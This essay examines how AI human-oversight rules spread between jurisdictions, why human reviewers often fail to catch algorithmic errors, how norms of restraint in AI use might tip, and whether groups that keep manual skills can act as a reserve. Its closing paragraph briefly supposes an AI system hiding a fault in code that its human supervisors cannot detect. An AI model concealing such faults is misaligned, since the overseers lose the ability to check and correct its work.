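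Peukert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clean control group, because the GDPR may have affected websites everywhere. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes this as a general difficulty in studying the law. Peukert and colleagues considered other explanations, including Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal two months earlier, and concluded that the sudden drop was probably due to the GDPR, though they avoid strong causal claims.

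Even if the GDPR caused the drop, Bradford's mechanism may not explain it. The law's reach was unclear in 2018, so some foreign websites may have removed trackers in case it applied to them, then put them back when nobody fined them. The websites that changed were also mostly less popular ones, not those of the large international companies that have the most reason to use one version everywhere.

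Other parts of the GDPR spread further. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users the rights both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. A company can automate much of the work of handling these requests, but it can't automate a human review. A closer test would be to check whether banks and employers that offer Europeans a human review under Article 22 also offer it to customers and applicants elsewhere.

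### Have other legislatures copied the duty?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, and requires the companies responsible to have people manage and supervise them. This resembles the EU's approach, but the penalties are far smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Breaking the EU's high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

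European influence on South Korea's AI law seems likely, because parliament passed it less than five months after the EU's AI Act entered into force and both laws single out systems by the harm they could do. But Korean legislators had been proposing AI bills since 2020, before the European Commission published its draft, and the resemblance alone doesn't show where they got the oversight duty. Committee records or earlier drafts showing that legislators took the clause from the European text would be better evidence.

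Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law is narrower than Article 14 of the EU's AI proposal and came before it, so it can't be a copy. It requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, this essentially means the reviewer must have "the authority to alter the decision under review".

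The evidence for European influence is stronger in Washington State than in South Korea. The phrase about legal and similarly significant effects in Washington's facial recognition law closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. European regulators had said in 2017 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Microsoft, which is based in Washington, extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. It also supported the facial recognition law, whose sponsor worked for the company. This fits the lobbying route that Siegmann and Anderljung describe, though it doesn't prove that the legislators were following Europe.

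Some countries arrived at similar rules separately. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Siegmann and Anderljung note that it is hard to distinguish governments that copy the EU from those that respond to the same problem.

A country can also copy another jurisdiction's law without keeping its human-review requirement. Brazil modelled its 2018 data protection law largely on the GDPR, and the original text let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. Before the law took effect, the government removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. When Congress tried to restore it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly start-ups'. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but another computer may carry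 it out. The cost of human review, which would discourage a firm from extending it abroad, also discouraged Brazil's government from requiring it.

### Would more human oversight help?

Even a human-oversight rule adopted everywhere would achieve little if people couldn't do the overseeing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made entirely by computer, some let officials overrule the computer, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that they all rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they mostly can't. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often do no better when the advice comes with an explanation.

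He also argues that these policies can do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about using faulty algorithms and letting them blame the human overseer for mistakes. If he is right, an oversight rule could increase delegation. For example, a benefits office that would never let a computer decide alone might give it most of the work once the law treats a clerk's signature as a safeguard.

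Other experiments support his doubts about people's abilities. Walter (2023) describes a 2022 online experiment in which participants couldn't identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He recommends using human overseers only where there is evidence that they prevent harm. He also claims that the AI Act doesn't consider human error in supervision, which isn't quite fair, since the 2021 draft already mentioned automation bias.

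Telling people about the problem may not be enough. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, both covered by the AI Act, and found that they followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair.

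The results are sometimes better than this. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. Oversight should therefore help most where AI is still weaker than people.

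A simple calculation shows why it becomes harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its mistakes but also spoils a share *f* of its correct decisions. If all errors are equally serious, the reviewer helps only if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*f*

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes reduces errors overall as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 5.6% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. Human review can still be useful for very accurate systems because some mistakes are much worse than others, and being able to stop a system during a rare disaster may outweigh many small errors. Review also gives people someone to appeal to. But an overseer with more cases than she can read is unlikely to provide any of these benefits.

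Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. They would also need public approval. A legislature that copied the European oversight duty could add a test of whether the oversight works, for example by planting errors to see whether staff catch them. Each organisation would have to test its own staff, but evidence about the product's design, such as whether an on-screen warning helps people notice mistakes, could be useful wherever the product is sold.

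## Can individual users shift the norm without an agreement?

Employers can follow an oversight rule and laboratories can sign an agreement, but most people who delegate to AI do so privately. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If they split the shared harm as the thirteen firms do, about 267 million of them would have to hold back before any of them gained. Nobody can negotiate for that many people or check whether they keep their promises.

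Large groups sometimes change their behaviour without negotiating. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the examples of smoking in public places, which went from normal to frowned upon, and handshakes, which suddenly became inappropriate during the COVID-19 pandemic. In norm tipping, common behaviour changes rapidly once a committed minority passes a critical size.

In the best-known experiment on tipping points, people gained by doing the same as others, whereas someone who gives up AI may lose by doing so. Many users seem to want a rule that binds everyone, but there is little evidence that they will stop using AI on their own.

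### One person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) describes people who decide whether to do something based partly on how many others already do it. A person's threshold is the share of the group she has to see join before she does.

He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

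Write *r*(*t*) for the share that has joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) for the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When they were close together, no more than about six people rioted. Once their standard deviation passed 12.2, nearly everyone did.

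The same could happen with 100 students who would each stop using AI for essays if enough others stopped. We couldn't tell from their average opinion in a survey whether they would stop.

Cascades may be less fragile if people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, the cascades generally reached everyone within 25 steps, or within ten steps in groups of 1,000. This is encouraging for a population as large as ChatGPT's users. But the average person in these groups would join once a quarter of the others had, and a little randomness can't do much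 if most people would keep using AI even after everyone else had stopped.

### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, in numbers that varied by group.

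In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the group, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% were. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

In Centola and colleagues' model, a player remembers roughly her last 12 partners and uses the name that would have matched most of them. If 15% of the group are confederates using the new name, the chance that at least seven of 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, about twenty times as high. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

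Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. The groups were also small, and the players' only attachment to the old name was the money they earned by using it.

### When holding back has a price

A player who switched names lost nothing once enough others had switched, but in the thirteen-firm game, a firm that holds back is 0.154 worse off however many others do the same. If people are in that position, no number of others holding back will be enough to make them join, so a committed minority of 25% will convert no one.

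Disapproval can change this. Suppose the players are thirteen colleagues instead of firms, and each colleague who holds back shows disapproval that lowers every delegator's payoff by 0.03. Someone who sees six others holding back would then lose 0.18 by delegating, more than the 0.154 she would gain. Six people committed to holding back could therefore lead the other seven to do the same.

But delegators may also look down on colleagues who work slowly without AI. If their disapproval carries the same penalty, it takes nine people committed to holding back to shift the group towards restraint. If everyone starts by holding back, four determined delegators are enough to shift it the other way, because people also gain privately from delegating.

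Groups can also stay stuck with a norm that most members would like to drop. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed participants' preferences, so that each had to weigh the gain from abandoning the old norm against the loss from acting differently from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. In the basic version of the experiment, described in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the threshold was 43% and the model predicted no change, even though participants knew each other's preferences.

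Participants who could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. Most groups abandoned the harmful norms when they had help reaching a common understanding of the benefits of change. With AI, such an understanding might not be enough, because each person could still gain by delegating after the norm had changed.

A decline in AI quality may not stop people in time either. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models how AI output enters the training data of later models and makes them worse. AI quality affects how much people use it, but their individually rational choices still reduce everyone's welfare. In the model, people make things in pairs and share the benefit equally, so someone who does a worse job with AI bears only half the loss.

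### Social media that users wish did not exist

Most of this is theory or artificial games, but economists have measured a similar trap with a real product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real payments could depend on the answers. The averages for active users were:

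| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted for leaving when the other participants at their university had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average student therefore valued her own account but would have paid to get rid of everyone's. The most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out. Students who didn't use TikTok disliked its presence even more. Bursztyn and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that including these students raised the average payment to remove TikTok to $43.

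The middle row suggests that voluntary quitting would stop at about 28% of TikTok users. While others stayed, 92% of users wanted to be paid to leave, and 72% still did when the others had been asked to leave too. In Granovetter's terms, those 72% wouldn't leave even after the other participants had. Yet 60% would have paid for everyone to leave. The change would have lasted only a month, though, and students who expected a permanent one might answer differently.

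The economists told students that the collective shutdown would happen only if two thirds of their university took part. Students put the chance of an Instagram shutdown at around 45%. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to this part of the study, so heavy users may be missing. But the result doesn't seem to come from the method or from a general dislike of technology companies, because students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted those apps to exist.

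A company in such a market can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone.

### Parents who pay for AI and want it banned

Three of these economists also worked on a comparable study of AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents answered for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. They would pay over 60% more, or about $11, if 80% of teenagers used AI than if 20% did.

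In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, about half also read that students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower in a later maths test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but were willing to pay as much as the others. But 57% of them said they would prefer a common rule that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who hadn't read the warning.

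In further experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI changed neither their opinion of its quality nor their support for a ban. This gives little support to another possible explanation, that parents pay more because they take other families' use as a sign that AI works well.

This is the closest evidence on AI to the delegation dilemma among individuals, but it is weaker than the social media study in one respect. The students backed their preference for removing everyone's accounts with money, while the parents only answered a survey question about a ban. Most parents who hadn't read the warning didn't want a ban. When a second experiment left out the short-term benefits of AI, the warning had a somewhat larger effect on what parents would pay, so their demand is at least somewhat sensitive to risk.

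In a survey of 200, a majority said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't, which hints that parents could also shift the norm back. But nearly 93% of the teenagers in the two main experiments had already used AI tools, so parents who wait for their child's peers to stop using them may wait a long time. A school could change what all of a child's classmates do at once, which is why the economists recommend coordinated decisions over information campaigns.

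### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Using AI at work can damage a person's reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI. They also rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none.

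Such disapproval could support restraint, but it depends on who is judging. In a hiring experiment, managers who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who did, while managers who often used it preferred such candidates. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. If more managers take up AI, their disapproval could shift to people who hold back.

Disapproval may also lead people to hide their AI use instead of reducing it. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, more than half of employees who used AI at work admitted hiding it. Colleagues then overestimate how much others are holding back. A norm against AI could seem strong for years, then break down quickly once people learn how many others have been ignoring it.

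PsyPost's *NoAIphobia* describes research in which students who depended heavily on AI were anxious about working without it, but also feared that others would think them lazy or dishonest for using it. The anxiety was strongly associated with wanting to keep using AI. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a class became more or less tolerant of AI use.

Some employers have already made delegation the norm. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. An employee there who holds back could get a worse review, as well as facing colleagues' disapproval.

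### Boycotts mostly change the supplier

Consumers can reduce a company's sales without a formal agreement. American sales of Bud Light fell by more than a quarter in 2023 after conservatives objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer, and sales stayed down for months. Boycotters could switch easily because stores sold other beers on the same shelf.

At least one boycott of an AI product has had a visible effect. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Defense Department for classified work, and campaigners urged users to quit. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from one day to the next. Anthropic had refused the department's terms, and its app, Claude, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

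We can't tell from such a jump how many people left for good, because few users remove the app on a normal day. The users who moved to Claude also kept delegating. A boycott like this can pressure a company over a particular decision, and a laboratory might gain customers by showing restraint that users care about. To reduce delegation, people would have to do the work themselves, which is harder than changing apps.

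### Does one person's choice make any difference?

If harm is additive, someone who holds back prevents a little of it. The philosophical problem arises when one person's choice almost never changes the outcome, as when harm occurs only past a threshold. Someone might then conclude that she has no reason to hold back, even for other people's sake.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects this conclusion in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens he has sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

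Mark Budolfson replied in a 2019 article that real supply chains don't work like this. Shops throw unsold meat away, wholesalers keep stocks, and farmers respond to rough forecasts, so a change in one customer's purchases usually has no effect on the farm. If a customer's chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens is only one in 1,000, her expected effect is a fortieth of a chicken. He argues that the average effect of all customers is therefore a poor guide to the expected effect of one.

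Defenders of Kagan's argument answer that stocks and waste move the thresholds but can't remove them. If 1,000 customers leaving one after another would reduce production by 1,000 chickens, the average departure must reduce it by one. A customer can expect a smaller effect only if she has reason to think that she is far from the next threshold. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2011 that a person who gives up a pound of chicken reduces production by only about 0.76 pounds, because lower prices lead others to eat more. But they based this estimate on how whole markets respond to prices, so Budolfson could say that the estimate assumes what he disputes.

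What a person knows about the threshold therefore decides much of the argument. Take a university of 1,000 students where the norm tips towards restraint once 250 have committed themselves, and each student then gains 1. A student who gives up AI loses 0.2. She makes the difference only if exactly 249 others have committed themselves:

| What she believes about the number of others | Chance that she tips the norm | Expected gain to all students |
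|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 200 to 299 | 1% | 10 |
| Around 200, with a standard deviation of 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Around 50, with a standard deviation of 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the first two rows, the expected gain is larger than what she loses by holding back, so by Kagan's reasoning she should hold back even though she will almost certainly change nothing. The last row is closer to Budolfson's view, and probably to the situation of most people who give up AI today. They may still persuade a few others or help bring about a rule, but they can't count on being the person whose choice shifts the norm.

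Even in the first row, her own expected gain from holding back is only 0.01, a twentieth of what she gives up. Kagan's argument can give her a moral reason to hold back, but her private incentive to delegate stays almost the same.

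## Is a minority that keeps human skills useful if it loses the competition?

A student who gives up AI probably won't change what her classmates do, but she will still know how to write an essay. Similarly, a hospital that keeps its radiologists may lose money without slowing other hospitals' adoption of AI, but it may also be the only one that can read a scan when the software fails.

A competence reserve is made up of people or organisations that can still do the work others have delegated to AI. They could take over in an emergency, notice mistakes that others no longer recognise, or teach people again if society decided to take back some of that work. The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether using AI erodes skill, but if it does, the reserve's skills will become scarcer and more valuable.

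People with manual skills have helped organisations recover from several automation failures. But none of these failures involved AI, and most of the helpers worked for the organisations that had automated, not for rivals that had refused to.

### Closing the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors' systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and disabled the devices that the control rooms needed to close them again, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power within six hours. They were still running the substations manually more than two months later.

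The Ukrainian companies had automated enough for hackers to open their breakers remotely, but they still had field staff with the skill to close them. Nobody had planned these staff as a reserve. US Senator Jim Risch thought Ukraine had partly thwarted the attack only because its less sophisticated grid still relied on people (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2017). SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, points out in its analysis *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that more automated utilities may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

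The evidence for the attack is good. American officials relied on interviews and couldn't independently review the technical evidence, but SANS specialists saw some of it and rated the attack as confirmed in SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). It is harder to say how much harm the engineers prevented, because we don't know how long the power would have been off without them. The attack was also a fairly easy test for the engineers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the day was unusually mild, people in the area were used to power cuts, and hospitals had generators.

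### Pensioners and paper at Norsk Hydro

In March 2019 the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which had 35,000 employees in 40 countries, suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. The company refused to pay. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes how people pulled manuals out of filing cabinets and did everything by hand for weeks. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*.

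The attack did the most damage to the division that presses aluminium into shape. Nine days later, three of its units were running at 80% to 85% on average, while the unit that makes building systems had reached only 40% to 50%, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. By 5 April, Norsk Hydro reported that the three units were at around 90% and the building systems unit at around 75%. Full recovery took several months, and Microsoft puts the financial impact at nearly $71 million.

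None of these accounts gives the number of pensioners who returned or compares plants that had their help with plants that didn't. Much of the recovery depended more on improvisation than on rare skill. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes managers at one plant printing orders on old computers from storage and salespeople carrying the paper to the workers. The ransomware also didn't directly affect the control systems. Microsoft helped with the recovery and sells security products, so it has an interest in telling a success story.

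### The Navy's return to the stars

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The US Navy gradually stopped teaching it after satellite navigation (GPS) became available. Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015) reports that the Navy's training programme at civilian universities dropped the subject in 2000 and that the Naval Academy did so in 2006. The Associated Press's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that training for ships' navigators resumed in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015 because the Navy had become worried about cyberattacks.

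The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its course. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the argument for a competence reserve, because an institution outside the Navy had kept the skill and helped to restore it.

A private attempt to preserve celestial navigation failed. In the early 1980s a retired captain, Terry Carraway, founded the Navigation Foundation to keep in touch with people who had taught the skill, in case an emergency forced the country to switch off GPS. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway said, the old navigators had all died.

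The Navy's recovery has taken more than a decade, though the Navy was not rushing. The Naval Academy's new lessons lasted only three hours and covered theory. SlashGear's *No Radar Or GPS* reports that in 2022 the USS *Essex* sailed from Hawaii to San Diego navigating only by the sky, and stayed within one nautical mile of its intended position for most of the five days. An officer had trained the crew before they left, so the voyage is weak evidence of what the rest of the fleet could do. GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025) stresses that mastery takes practice at sea. By 2026 the Navy had lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks to seven and ordered all ships on open-ocean voyages to practise, according to DVIDS's *Steering the Fleet*.

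### How many people does a reserve need?

A reserve that has to take over immediately needs enough people for the most urgent work. If it only has to teach others, it can be much smaller, provided there is time to train them. Suppose 1,000 experts remain and each can train two people at once. If training takes a year and the newly trained people then teach too, there will be 27,000 experts after three years. If training takes five years, as it may in medicine, reaching the same number takes fifteen years.

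The reserve may also have to wait a long time. If AI has a 2% chance of failing badly each year, someone who works for 35 years has about a 50% chance of never having to step in. The skill must therefore pass to people who have never needed it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how skills pass between generations in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of *N*. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short of the expert by *a*. But learners vary, with a spread of *b*, and a few turn out better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

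−*a* + *b*(ln *N* + 0.577)

The skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives a critical population of

*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

Below this number, the skill declines a little in each generation. Here are some examples:

| *a*/*b* | Critical population | Change per generation in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +1.5*b* |
| 7 | about 620 | +0.5*b* |
| 8 | about 1,670 | −0.5*b* |
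| 9 | about 4,550 | −1.5*b* |

A skill that is slightly harder to copy can therefore need a much larger group to sustain it, because raising *a*/*b* by one multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. Better teaching lowers the critical population, so good manuals and simulators might help a small reserve more than recruiting hundreds of extra people.

Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had much simpler tools than people on the Australian mainland when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off at least 10,000 years earlier, and he argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain skills such as making bone tools. With perhaps 4,000 people on the island, the formula predicts a decline only for skills with *a*/*b* above about 8.9.

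The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life, and that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on population size. If he is right, the Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in small societies often learn from their parents instead of seeking out the best expert. They also argued that the archaeological evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and complex culture. Henrich and several colleagues rejected these criticisms the same year.

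Some experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism. Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two to sixteen, and reported in 2013 that larger groups were better at preserving a complicated fishing-net design. But nobody has measured *a* and *b* for reading scans or writing software, so we can't use the model to work out how many radiologists to keep. The model also assumes that every generation includes *N* learners. The Navigation Foundation kept in touch with people who already had the skill, and without new learners it would have died out however many members it started with.

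### Who would pay for it?

Suppose one of the thirteen hospitals keeps its radiologists at a cost of 0.2 a year. If AI fails everywhere, they can read the most urgent scans for all thirteen, sparing each hospital a loss of 1. This reserve is worth its cost to society if

yearly chance of failure × loss avoided > yearly cost

The reserve avoids a loss of 13, so it is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 1.5% a year, or about one failure in 65 years. But the hospital that pays for the radiologists avoids a loss of only 1 for itself, so it gains only if the chance is above 20%. At 5%, the reserve is worth over three times its cost, yet no hospital would pay for it alone. In a volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a hospital would pay if it knew that no other hospital would.

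The hospital could sell the others a right to its help for as little as 0.015 a year each. But the others might refuse to pay, expecting its doctors to treat urgent patients anyway.

A government could fund the reserve instead, as the United States funds the Merchant Marine Academy. This suits skills that no employer uses any more, but a reserve that nobody has needed for twenty years is an obvious target for cuts. The Naval Academy cut its main course in celestial navigation after a review committee judged it outdated. Governments may also find it easier to fund research than to pay people to keep up their skills. After the attack in Ukraine, two US senators proposed a two-year programme in which national laboratories would study analogue devices and manual procedures for the power grid (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks*,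 2017). Both houses of Congress later passed versions of the bill (Fairley, *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*). The programme could identify good fallback methods, but utilities would still have to pay people to practise them.

Licensing rules could require every new radiologist to pass an examination without AI. This would provide a steady supply of people learning to read scans unaided, and no hospital would fall behind its rivals, because all would share the same burden. But a doctor who passes at thirty may have lost much of that skill by fifty.

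Practice requirements address that problem. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But such rules are hard to enforce. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

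Rules can also require people to practise the wrong skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reported in 2014 that the pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, if a hospital made its doctors read a few easy scans each month, they might stay good at routine scans but lose the judgement needed for harder ones.

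Practice requirements look like the best choice for failures that people must handle within hours, because the skilled people are already where the failure happens, as they were in Ukraine. If everyone keeps some skill, society also depends less on a minority that may go out of business before anyone needs its skills.

### When the old skills are not enough

Skills can become obsolete even if people keep practising them. Programmers who have always written their own code may be unable to take over a program that AI has been rewriting for ten years. A reserve also needs equipment and records as well as people. The Ukrainian engineers could restore the power because they could still close the breakers by hand, and Norsk Hydro still had its paper manuals.

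The minority may also be too small or too poor to act. A hospital that keeps its radiologists but loses most of its patients to cheaper rivals may eventually have to dismiss them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist delegation to lose influence, and in their scenario there may be no sudden failure that makes everyone turn to the minority for help. Norsk Hydro's managers knew within hours that their computers had failed, and they had the authority to go back to paper. If AI gradually took over government while most services kept improving, officials might never ask for the old skills back.

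Even if the reserve survives, knowing how to do a task is different from being able to supervise an AI system that does it better. Sometimes a modest human skill is enough to catch large errors. A good celestial navigator can find her position to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. She can't correct its small errors, but she would notice if a hacker had shifted the ship's apparent position by ten miles. A Navy instructor told DVIDS that trainees who start with manual methods learn to notice when the display looks wrong.

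This works because she can use the stars to check the answer independently. Many decisions that people delegate to AI offer no such check. A programmer may find nothing wrong with code in which an AI system has hidden a fault, and a doctor may not be able to tell whether an AI's unusual diagnosis is a mistake or something she missed. Supervising these systems requires other skills, such as designing tests that expose hidden faults, and people who avoid AI altogether are unlikely to learn them.
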